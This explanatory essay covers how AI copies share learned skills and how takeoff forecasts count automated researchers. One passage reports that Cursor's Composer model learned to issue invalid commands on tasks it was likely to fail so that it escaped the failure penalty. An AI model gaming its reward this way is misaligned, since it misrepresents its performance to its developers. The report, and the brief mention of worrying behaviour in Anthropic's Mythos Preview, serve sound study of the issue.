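# Shared Learning Across AI Copies and the Speed of AI Research

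## What does it mean for AI copies to share a skill?

Shared learning among AI copies means that what one running instance of a model learns becomes available to the other instances. Human organisations share what their members learn through teaching, meetings and manuals, which takes a long time. An AI model is a file, so its owner may be able to skip much of that work. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because most of them treat automated researchers as a larger human workforce. The popular version of the idea comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his research on how neural networks learn. MIT Sloan reported him as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it.

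Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 AI agents (models that work through long tasks in steps, running code and reading the results) on machine-learning research. One agent spends two days investigating a sudden jump in error during a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It finds that the cause is a few corrupted batches of data rather than a badly chosen setting, the more obvious explanation, and it can now tell the two problems apart. The other 999 agents need the same ability, and the laboratory can give it to them in four quite different ways, which popular accounts tend to confuse.

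### Weights, training and context

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and together they hold what the model has learned. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion of them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives three examples, -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191, and says that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such figures what a model's developers had trained it to do.

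The weights start out random and training adjusts them. The training program shows the model a batch of data, measures the error, and calculates for every weight the direction and size of the change that this batch calls for. That list of changes is the gradient. Write the weights as θ and the gradient as g, and one step of training is

θ_new = θ_old + ηg

where η is a small number that keeps each step short. (Textbooks usually define g with the opposite sign and subtract it.) A long training run repeats this step a great many times.

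To make a new model, developers usually start with the weights of an existing one, called the base model, rather than random numbers. Training those weights further on a narrower task or on new experience is called fine-tuning. A copy is one running instance of a model, so a laboratory that loads the same weights onto 1,000 sets of chips has 1,000 copies.

Context is the text and other input that a copy can read while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own notes. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, accepts up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading context does not change the model's weights. A chatbot's "memory" of a user's name works the same way. Transformer describes it as stored chat information that the model consults much like a file attachment.

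So the agent that spent two days on the failed run has the same weights it started with. Its discovery is in its context, which records what it tried and what happened. If the laboratory closes the session without saving anything, even that agent loses the discovery.

### What identical copies have to share

Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay *What will GPT 2030 look like*, which forecasts language models at the end of the decade, attributes copies' ability to share knowledge to their "having identical model weights". Taken literally, this is puzzling, because identical weights hold identical knowledge, which leaves nothing in the weights for one copy to give another.

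The puzzle goes away once we separate the starting point from the later changes. Copy i has weights θ₀ + Δᵢ, where θ₀ is the base weights and Δᵢ is the change made by further training. Δᵢ is zero for all 1,000 agents until somebody trains one of them, and until then they can exchange only text. After training, the common starting point helps because a given weight does the same job in every copy, which isn't true of two models with unrelated weights. A change worked out on one copy therefore still makes sense when the laboratory applies it to another.

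### Four routes from one agent to a thousand

Copying is the simplest way to share a skill. The laboratory turns the agent's record into training data, fine-tunes the base model on it, and switches all 1,000 agents to the result. *What will GPT 2030 look like* suggests that an improvement fine-tuned into a single model could spread this way to all its other instances at once. Nothing needs reconciling, because every agent drops its old weights. But the switch also erases whatever the other agents had learned in their own weights, and any flaw in the new weights spreads to every agent.

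Combining skills from several agents is harder. Suppose the laboratory has meanwhile fine-tuned a second agent to write faster code for its chips and a third to catch statistical errors. It wants one model with all three skills, but switching everyone to the first agent's weights would lose two of them. It needs a single set of weights that does what Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ each did separately, although one change may raise a weight that another lowers. Engineers try to do this by merging (arithmetic on the weights) or distillation (training one model to reproduce the outputs of others), and how well either works has to be tested. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical central AI that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn, and it assumes that this kind of combining works. Patel gave a 25% chance that the essay roughly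 describes future AI firms.

With pooling, no agent becomes a specialist. All 1,000 log their failed runs and what turned out to be wrong, and the laboratory trains one set of weights on the whole collection and gives it to everyone. The result can be a skill that no single agent had, since each may have met the failure only once, too rarely to see a pattern. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes a close relative: thousands of identical agents look at different datasets and share what they learned by averaging their weight changes. The arithmetic behind this is exact in one case. If N copies start from the same weights and each computes one gradient on an equal amount of data, then

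g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

is the gradient that one copy would have got from all the data together. The equality breaks once the copies take many steps on their own before averaging, because each then computes its later gradients from different weights. At that point the laboratory is back to combining.

The fourth route is to write the lesson down. The agent writes a page on how to tell corrupted data from a bad setting, and the other copies look it up when they need it. No weights change, so a mistake is easy to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But each copy has to find the page and use some of its context to read it, and reading about a skill may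 not be enough to learn it. Human researchers also write things down, so this route is the least distinctive of the four.

### How fast is "instant"?

Patel's essay has AI firms that can "instantly propagate ideas across the organization". For one part of the process this is nearly true already.

Running copies gain a newly trained skill by loading the new weights. Systems that train models by trial and error (reinforcement learning) often use one group of chips for training and another for running copies, and they send new weights from the first to the second after every training step. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 others in about 1.3 seconds, where earlier systems needed 10 to 100 seconds. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which an update of about 260 gigabytes took 15 to 18 seconds. Little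 of that time was spent on the network transfer, which took about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, and the rest went to gathering, converting and loading the weights.

The copies usually stop work while the new version loads. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up the common arrangement, in which everything waits until the slowest machine has the complete new version. It cites a report of chips standing idle for up to 27% of running time for this reason. That delay is significant for a system that updates after every training step, but trivial for a laboratory that updates its research agents once a day. These timings all come from machines wired closely together, so agents spread over several data centres would take longer to update. Even so, loading is unlikely to be the bottleneck for the 999.

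Producing the new weights is harder, and training on the agent's one-page note probably wouldn't be enough. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights* (July 2026) studies invented facts written into Qwen3 models, a family of open models. It finds that models trained on the bare statement of a fact could repeat the fact much better than they could use it. Training on varied restatements cut that gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. A diagnostic skill presumably needs at least as much variety as a fact does, including many failed runs with different causes and some way to mark the diagnosis right or wrong. New training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

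Somebody then has to test the result, because a bad habit learned from pooled experience reaches every copy as easily as a skill does. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor pools the experience of its Composer coding model by collecting billions of tokens of user interactions, turning users' reactions into reward signals and adjusting the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got notably worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

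Approving an update can take longer than testing it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to updating a released model is "loss of certification", because every test report, safety review and outside sign-off refers to one exact set of weights. A model used only inside a laboratory needs less approval, but it still needs some. The AI company Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let its Claude Mythos Preview model work more widely as an agent within the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. The review was for a whole new model, and a laboratory might approve a small fine-tune faster.

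Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of the delay. Suppose 100 of the other 999 agents would meet the same failure, evenly spread over the next ten days, and each would lose two days to it, as the first agent did. Together they would lose 200 agent-days. If the skill reaches everyone in five hours, the laboratory saves nearly all of that time. If it arrives after a week, only 30 of those agents have yet to meet the failure, so the laboratory saves about 60 agent-days. A written note could go out within minutes and save more time than the skill would in either case, provided the note works.

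### Do models in use still run on fixed weights?

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. The model then learns nothing from conversations with users until the developer prepares another version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the gap between updates at weeks to months. In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues) still opened by saying that a language model is "trained once and frozen".

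The clearest exception is Cursor, which described its five-hour cycle in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Even there, each version has fixed weights while it is in service, but the interval between versions is very short. Others sell the same service for specialised models. Inc. Russia reported in November on Trajectory, an 18-person startup whose platform retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own applications. It has users in contract analysis and company valuation.

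Research has gone further than products. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents update their weights during deployment. On the one adversarial task they tried, these updates carried over to later tasks better than in-context learning did and caused less forgetting. In October, Google researchers publicised a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input and moves what it learned in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as a design that may or may not ship.

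Fan and colleagues report a stranger result. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers to maths problems and a limited number of test runs, and switched off all ordinary training. The model edited its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, after a session of a few hours on a single chip. If that held up more widely, producing new weights could take much less computing than the fine-tuning described above. However, the task was to reduce a known fault, answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, which is some way from acquiring a new skill. Each session also began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight reported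 sessions, and that the newspaper found no independent replication.

In late 2026, the weights of frontier general-purpose models still normally stay fixed between releases. The 999 agents would most likely get the lesson as text first, and then in their weights at the next update if the laboratory thought it was worth including.

### The claim to test

None of this yet shows that sharing speeds up research. The claim that matters for forecasts is that shared learning lets AI copies produce more research than the same number of human-like researchers. Because people already share what they learn, the fair comparison is with 1,000 researchers of equal ability and speed who can talk and read each other's notes, but cannot exchange weights or train on each other's experience. Forecasters already discount the output of such a group because its members get in each other's way (the parallelization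 penalty), so the question is whether shared learning offsets some of that discount, or more than all of it.

Measuring output also requires care. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. The number of experiments is a better measure but still ambiguous. OpenAI said in September 2026 that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, and noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

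A proper test would therefore hold the chips fixed. Two groups of 1,000 agents would get the same base model, computing budget and month to work. One group could copy, combine and pool what its members learn, but the computing this takes would count against its budget. The other could communicate only in the ways people can. The test would then compare the research findings that survive checking, or the quality of the models each group builds. The claim is true if the first group comes out ahead, and a forecast would also need the size of the lead.

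## How do takeoff models count AI researchers?

Forecasters have had to do without such a test. Instead they take an equation that economists use for human research and put AI copies in the place of the people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

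Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that makes the units match. The exponent λ (lambda) is called the parallelization penalty, although a higher λ means a smaller penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and at any lower value it less than doubles it. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the more work each further percentage gain takes as A grows.

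Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts almost everything except hardware as "software": network designs, training methods, data, fine-tuning, prompts and the programs that let several models work together as an agent. A sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), measures all of this in copies. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies, and any other improvement that speeds up research by the same amount also counts as one doubling. This definition determines how much of shared learning the models leave out.

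### When progress feeds on itself

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, c · L^λ · A^(−β). With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software supplies more researchers, because the same chips run more copies. If L grows in proportion to A, we can put A in its place, and the growth rate becomes

c · A^(λ−β)

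Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7%, so the next doubling arrives sooner. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, and progress slows down however fast it was at the start. Forecasters usually compare the two exponents using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

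Most models also include the chips that researchers need for experiments. Forethought's sequel gives labour and experiment chips equal weight, which halves the exponent on labour. With its median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. This is just above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

### What a thousandfold increase is worth

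Forecasters consider scenarios in which the number of researchers rises by a factor of 1,000. Forethought, for example, uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to sketch a takeoff in which 30,000 automated researchers become 30 million, each also faster and more capable by the end.

The value of λ determines how much the extra researchers add. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 with his *Takeoff speeds report*, uses 0.7, the highest value in the models discussed here. Kannegieter ran that model with different penalties and, on the best-guess settings, got full automation in 2040 with λ at 0.7. Lowering λ to 0.1 added about five years. The delay is small for such a severe penalty, presumably because growing spending on chips drives much of the progress before AI takes over the research. Davidson later co-wrote both Forethought papers, and the sequel uses 0.6.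 The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, uses about 0.5.

| λ | 1,000 times more researchers count as | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 126 times more | Davidson's 2023 model |
| 0.6 | 63 times more | Forethought's sequel |
| 0.5 | 32 times more | AI Futures Model |
| 0.4 | 16 times more | shown for comparison |

These figures are for labour alone. Once Forethought's equal weighting of labour and chips comes in, the 63 shrinks to about 8.

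The penalty applies to extra copies but not to extra speed. Forethought's simulation starts when a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the simple version of the equation, the extra speed multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, while the extra copies multiply it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together they make progress about 15 times faster. The penalty therefore roughly halves the rate of progress at this step. Shared learning could remove the whole penalty only if it let 30 copies work as well as one researcher thinking 30 times faster.

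### What λ rests on

We can't work out λ from AI's growth record. Under the equation, when software grows steadily, the number of times it doubles for each doubling of researchers is λ/β, so the data give only that ratio. Tadepalli makes this point formally. For computer vision, Forethought takes a figure of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 fits this exactly, and so does a λ of 0.35 with a β of 0.25. With the higher λ, researchers get in each other's way less, but the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

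Forecasters have worked much harder on r than on λ. Forethought starts with an r of 1.4 and adjusts it five times. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then cuts the figure to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines on which to find easy gains, and to 1.2 because it expects returns to worsen by 2030. Each step is debatable, but Forethought explains all of them. For λ, its main text gives only the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month, and then the value 0.6. AI Futures openly says that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses. A λ of 0.5 or 0.7 could still be right, but both values look more like informed judgement than a measurement of human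 teams.

It is also unclear what λ is meant to cover. For Tadepalli, it represents duplicated work. A similar exponent in Epoch AI's GATE model represents how much research efforts on chips crowd each other out. The joke that nine women can't make a baby in one month is about steps that have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) writes that a million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, divide themselves among promising directions and fit their work together to be useful. He adds that new copies can skip the years of education and onboarding that people need. A single exponent combines the losses from duplication, sequential steps and poor coordination without showing how much each contributes.

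Shared learning would reduce only some of these losses. A new copy loads the current weights, so training newcomers takes almost no time. If the agent that diagnosed the corrupted data can pass on its skill, other agents waste less time on the same failure. But sharing can't shorten an experiment whose second half has to wait for the first. And if the same training leads every copy to the same idea, duplicated work could get worse. So even a precise λ for human teams wouldn't give us λ for copies unless we also knew how much each loss contributes to it.

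The human figure also reflects a lot of sharing, since the researchers behind the computer-vision record read each other's papers and used each other's code. Their λ, whatever its value, measures the penalty that remained after this sharing.

### Where sharing could enter the models

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how many AI workers could run in a given year from the computing available and the amount needed to run one AI that can do virtually any cognitive task. This count would be the same whether the copies pooled everything they learned or shared nothing. Any benefit from sharing would have to come through λ or better software. The report's main measure of takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

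The first Forethought paper examines whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation if the stock of chips stayed fixed. It measures past research effort by the number of human researchers. The two main obstacles it considers, limited computing for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, could slow progress. Sharing among copies could speed it up, but the paper's basic loop, in which AI systems replace human researchers and improve their own software, has no separate term for this.

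Forethought's sequel assumes that software can't improve forever and estimates how far away the limit is. One item in that estimate, coordination, comes close to shared learning. People coordinate through language, which is slow and imprecise, whereas copies might exchange the numbers inside their networks directly. Forethought guesses that this could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. This exchange is communication rather than learning, since it doesn't change any copy's weights, but both depend on the AIs being copies.

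Counting coordination as part of the limit gives it little influence on the forecast. In the model, r falls steadily from its starting value to zero as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. The median distance to the limit is 11 factors of ten, and coordination accounts for at most one of them. Leaving it out would therefore shorten the accelerating stretch by at most about a tenth, and wouldn't change the initial speed-up, λ or the starting value of r.

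Another item in the same estimate may include more of the effect of shared learning. Forethought allows a factor of 10 to 100,000 because a human brain learns only from the little data a person can collect in a lifetime. A model trained on the experience of many copies doesn't have this restriction. Here too, though, the benefit only moves the limit further away.

Forethought's list of limitations includes the assumption of smooth trends, the fixed supply of chips and the uncertainty of all the inputs, but not shared learning. Forethought also acknowledges more broadly that the model doesn't represent how AIs would improve software at all. A defender could reply that the overall trend is meant to capture many mechanisms, including sharing.

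The AI Futures Model is more detailed and applies the λ penalty only to coding. It separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and interpreting the results. The model raises the amount of coding labour to the power λ, combines that with the chips available for experiments, and multiplies the result by taste. It measures taste as the average over the people and AIs still doing the job, so a thousand identical copies have the same taste as one.

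In this model, AI taste improves with effective compute, which is the computing used for training adjusted for better software. The rate is based on how quickly earlier AIs moved through the human range on a variety of measures. The number of experiments the copies have run does not directly affect it. If taste comes largely from seeing how experiments turn out, this could be a serious omission, because 1,000 agents see far more experiments than any person does in a career. It could also change the result a lot, since on Lifland's settings better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. If the model leaves out something that speeds up progress, the gap is therefore more likely to be in taste than in λ. Most other models have no separate term for taste, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists taste among the things still to be modeled.

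The AI Futures team also adjusts its results by judgement. Lifland raised his chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI would also automate chip production and the wider economy, and because laboratories could shift to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo thinks that shared learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for AI's need for far more data than a person. On this view, sharing helps AI reach human-level research, which is a weaker claim than that it multiplies the output of AIs already at that level. One member of the team has agreed that AIs and people should ideally have different parallelization penalties.

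*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one sector of the economy makes research in other sectors more productive, with the extra output paying for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. These spillovers between sectors would exist even if every AI worked alone, so a model would still need a separate term for what AI copies learn from one another.

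Tadepalli objects to counting researchers in a single unit. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1, and he estimates them at 3.45 and 1.07 respectively. Shared learning could improve either, by giving copies a skill they lacked or by saving them from wasted runs. If his estimates are right, avoiding wasted runs matters more, because work per chip is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

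He also restricts λ to 1 or less, which rules out a group that achieves more than the sum of its members. But the strongest claims for pooling imply that such a group is possible, since pooled experience might produce a skill that no single agent could have learned.

### How much is already counted?

Some of these gains are already modeled because of how Forethought defines software. Suppose that halfway through a takeoff the AIs invent a better way of merging weights, and 1,000 copies can now do research that used to take 2,000. By Forethought's definition, software has doubled. The equation already includes discoveries of this kind, with the usual research effort needed to make them, so adding a separate bonus would count them twice. Developers have also pooled learning for years, for example by averaging gradients from many chips in one training run, and any gains from that are already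 part of the trend that forecasters extend.

The definition doesn't cover sharing that copies could do from the first day. When a laboratory replaces its researchers with copies, the new workforce may have a different λ before anyone has improved the software. Trammell thinks the switch could bring a large one-time jump in how well researchers work in parallel, but that a ceiling would remain.

The initial speed-up may already include part of that jump. Forethought's median estimate is that software progress becomes 8 times faster. This is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. Any of them who pictured the AIs sharing what they learn will have included the effect of that sharing. The 15-fold estimate from the simple equation leaves it out, because the equation uses the ordinary λ of 0.6 for the copies. Forethought's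 range for the speed-up, from 2 to 32 times, is wide enough to fit estimates that include shared learning and estimates that don't.

The starting value of r is harder to defend, because it comes from the record of human researchers. If ideas get harder to find at the same rate whoever is looking for them, then

r for copies = r for people × (λ for copies / λ for people)

Forethought's simulations don't make this correction. They draw r and the exponent on labour, λ, independently. That is reasonable when the uncertainty is about human researchers, because the data fix r, the ratio of λ to β, so a higher λ implies a higher β. But replacing people with copies would change λ and not β. Raising only λ in Forethought's online tool to represent better sharing would therefore leave r unchanged and miss the effect on whether progress accelerates.

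An experiment could measure λ for copies directly. Trammell suggests giving the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Running each group once with shared learning and once without it would give a separate λ for each condition.

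## Why might AI copies learn together faster than a human organization?

Before language models existed, writers already expected copies to do better than people in such an experiment. They first worked out the idea for uploads, which are hypothetical software versions of particular human brains. An upload would think like the person it came from, so the thought experiment shows what copying alone would change.

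### The argument before language models

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is an early discussion of copying workers, focused on the labour market. It argues that if anyone could copy a worker quickly and cheaply, uploads (human minds emulated on computers) would multiply and wages would fall, although total wealth should rise. His later book *The Age of Em* adds that uploads would usually copy whole teams together, and that most copies would be temporary, ending after one short task. What a temporary copy learns is lost unless the copy reports it before it ends, so this kind of copying spreads what workers already knew but does little to spread what they learn on the job.

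Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that, although copies diverge after they are made, competition could favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Members of such a group would have little reason to withhold what they know from one another.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes a way digital minds could share what they learn. If skills form self-contained modules, one mind can master a skill and give the module to all the others. In the extreme case, a whole population could keep nearly all its skills in a few shared modules. Sotala also expects copies to misunderstand each other less, because they attach the same concepts to the same words. He says most of these advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify.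 Today's language models only partly meet that condition, because developers can modify them by fine-tuning but can't extract a skill as a separate part.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a billion copies of a program could synchronise regularly, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom notes that this needs a standard format for storing what is learned. It therefore wouldn't work between just any two AIs, or for the first uploads, so the minds that Hanson and Shulman discussed could copy themselves but not synchronise. Copies of one language model do have a common format, since they all start from the same weights.

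### Hinton's trillion bits

Hinton's argument starts from the averaging of weight changes described earlier. In the abstract of his talk *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, he notes that developers already use shared weights to process very large datasets in parallel. He credits this with letting chatbots such as GPT-4 learn thousands of times more than any one person.

In a podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton explained why people can't share what they learn by copying connection strengths, as AI copies can. Every brain is wired differently, so even a full list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be no use to another person.

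AI copies transfer trillions of bits a second, which Geoffrey Hinton says makes them "billions of times better" than people at sharing information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A sentence holds perhaps 100 bits, and Hinton thinks two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes.

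This is about right as a claim about transmission. His figure for speech may be low, since the blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* gives 39 to 60 bits a second, but a factor of five hardly matters here. The fastest machine transfer described earlier moved a trillion weights in about 1.3 seconds, or roughly 6 trillion bits a second at eight bits per weight.

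It is much less clear that the copies learn anything close to a trillion bits. In the passage, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that one update between two copies carries a thousand times as much information as a person remembers from a lifetime. It is implausible that a model learns that much from one batch of web pages.

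### Bits sent and bits learned

The mistake is to treat the length of a message as the amount of news in it. Suppose two copies have the same weights θ. One of them reads some data D and calculates an update g from θ and D. The second copy already has θ, so anything g can tell it about the world must have come from D:

information in g (for a copy that has θ) ≤ information in D

Suppose the complete record of the agent that spent two days on the failed training run is 200,000 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to store, so the record is 3.4 million bits long. An update to a trillion weights at 16 bits each is 16 trillion bits long. The update is almost 5 million times longer than the record, but it can't contain any fact about the failed run that the record lacks. The laboratory could send the record instead, and every copy could calculate the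 same update for itself.

Even 3.4 million bits is an overestimate, because a good model can predict much of what the record contains. Hinton makes the same point about people earlier in the interview. A listener who hears "fish and chips" learns almost nothing from "chips", but would learn a lot from "cucumber" in its place.

Sharing updates saves AI copies from repeating each other's learning. If 1,000 copies each gather one batch of data and every copy learns from every batch, they process a million batches in total. If each copy processes only its own batch and they average the resulting updates, they process 1,000. One copy could also process all 1,000 batches and share its weights, which would take the same total computing but much longer. A thousand employees who need the same lesson must each learn it individually, even if they attend the same lecture. The AI copies' advantage grows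 with their number, but sharing updates doesn't give them any more data to learn from.

Averaging is also a poor way to pass on a discovery that only one agent has made. If the other 999 agents never encountered corrupted data and their updates don't change the relevant weights, averaging shrinks the first agent's change to a thousandth of its size. Averaging, which Hinton calls "very democratic", suits copies that are all reading ordinary text. To pass on a rare lesson, the laboratory needs to train repeatedly on that one agent's record instead.

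### How little a failure can teach

In some kinds of training the laboratory records only whether an attempt succeeded. If the chance of success is p, the result of one attempt contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is largest, at exactly one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. On hard problems it is much smaller, because a failure is what everybody expected.

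| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits from 1,000 attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 469 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 81 |

A thousand attempts at a problem that agents solve 1% of the time therefore yield fewer bits of information than one of Hinton's sentences, even though the resulting update is a list of a trillion numbers.

Real experiments usually produce error curves, measurements and logs, and an agent that reads them can learn much more than it would from a pass or fail result. The agent in our example found the corrupted batches by looking at the data, which it could not have done knowing only that the run had failed. A yes-or-no answer can also be extremely valuable. For example, finding out whether a new training method still works on a model ten times larger might determine how a laboratory uses a year's computing.

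We can therefore infer very little about the speed of research from Hinton's ratio. Copies in a laboratory that can exchange weights in a second may still have to wait a month for a useful experimental result. Estimates of how fast copies learn in parallel, such as Steinhardt's, have to start from how much useful experience the copies collect.

### A firm made of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from the difficulty companies have in recruiting and training excellent people. A company that had one AI as good as Jeff Dean, a celebrated Google engineer, could have thousands of copies for the price of the chips. Because all the copies would share one training cost, it would make sense to give the AI far more expertise than a company could justify giving a single employee.

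Patel also suggests that a company could copy a small team that already works well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. Patel imagines several ways for the firm's central AI to absorb what its copies learn: written summaries, direct exchange of the numbers inside the networks, and precise edits to the weights.

The essay borrows from the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks outstanding companies fail to clone themselves and take over every market because they are made of people, who can't be copied. Companies can't even reproduce themselves reliably over time, which is why they lose their early efficiency. An AI firm could save a copy of a department that works and start it again elsewhere.

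Patel's historical evidence comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as "collective brains" that innovate more when information moves freely among many minds. Patel infers that millions of AIs that share information perfectly would innovate very quickly. I think the inference is weaker than it looks, because the people in Henrich's societies led different lives, and a million copies of one model may have far fewer different ideas.

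Patel has low confidence in the whole picture, and the essay adds two cautions. First, internal planning drifts away from reality unless something outside corrects it. For companies that correction is profit and loss, which arrives slowly, and for research laboratories it is experiments. Second, Patel suggests in a note that AIs may do better to keep communicating in separate symbols, even if they could exchange their internal numbers directly. Squeezing a thought into a few symbols forces the sender to work out what matters.

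*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) makes a similar point about people. It traces language, and the mechanisms that let culture accumulate over generations, to the limited amount of information one brain can pass to another. Machines that can transfer data or states of computation directly don't have this limit, so they may not develop the same abilities. If Patel's note is right, lacking some of those abilities could be a disadvantage. A laboratory that can share everything with everyone still has to decide which information is worth keeping.

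### Where human organizations lose time

The case for copies also depends on how much time people lose in learning from each other, and on whether copying would save it.

The longest delay comes before a researcher starts work. Sotala puts it at two to three decades from birth, depending on the job, and it has grown for leading researchers. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. He estimated that they became active in research at about 23 at the start of the century and about 31 at the end. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of knowledge, so its members specialise more and work in larger teams. His data on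 individual inventors fit this account, although the way universities organise degrees and careers may explain part of the later start.

Copying removes this delay for every copy after the first, although somebody still has to train that one and keep it up to date. If a single model knows several fields well, a project may also need fewer specialists, and they may spend less time explaining things to each other.

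Some skills are hard to pass on even to trained people. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. His 1974 paper *The TEA Set* reports that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and that those that did succeed had personal contact with people who had already made one work. The study was small and covered only one device, but it shows that a published description can leave out knowledge that even motivated experts need.

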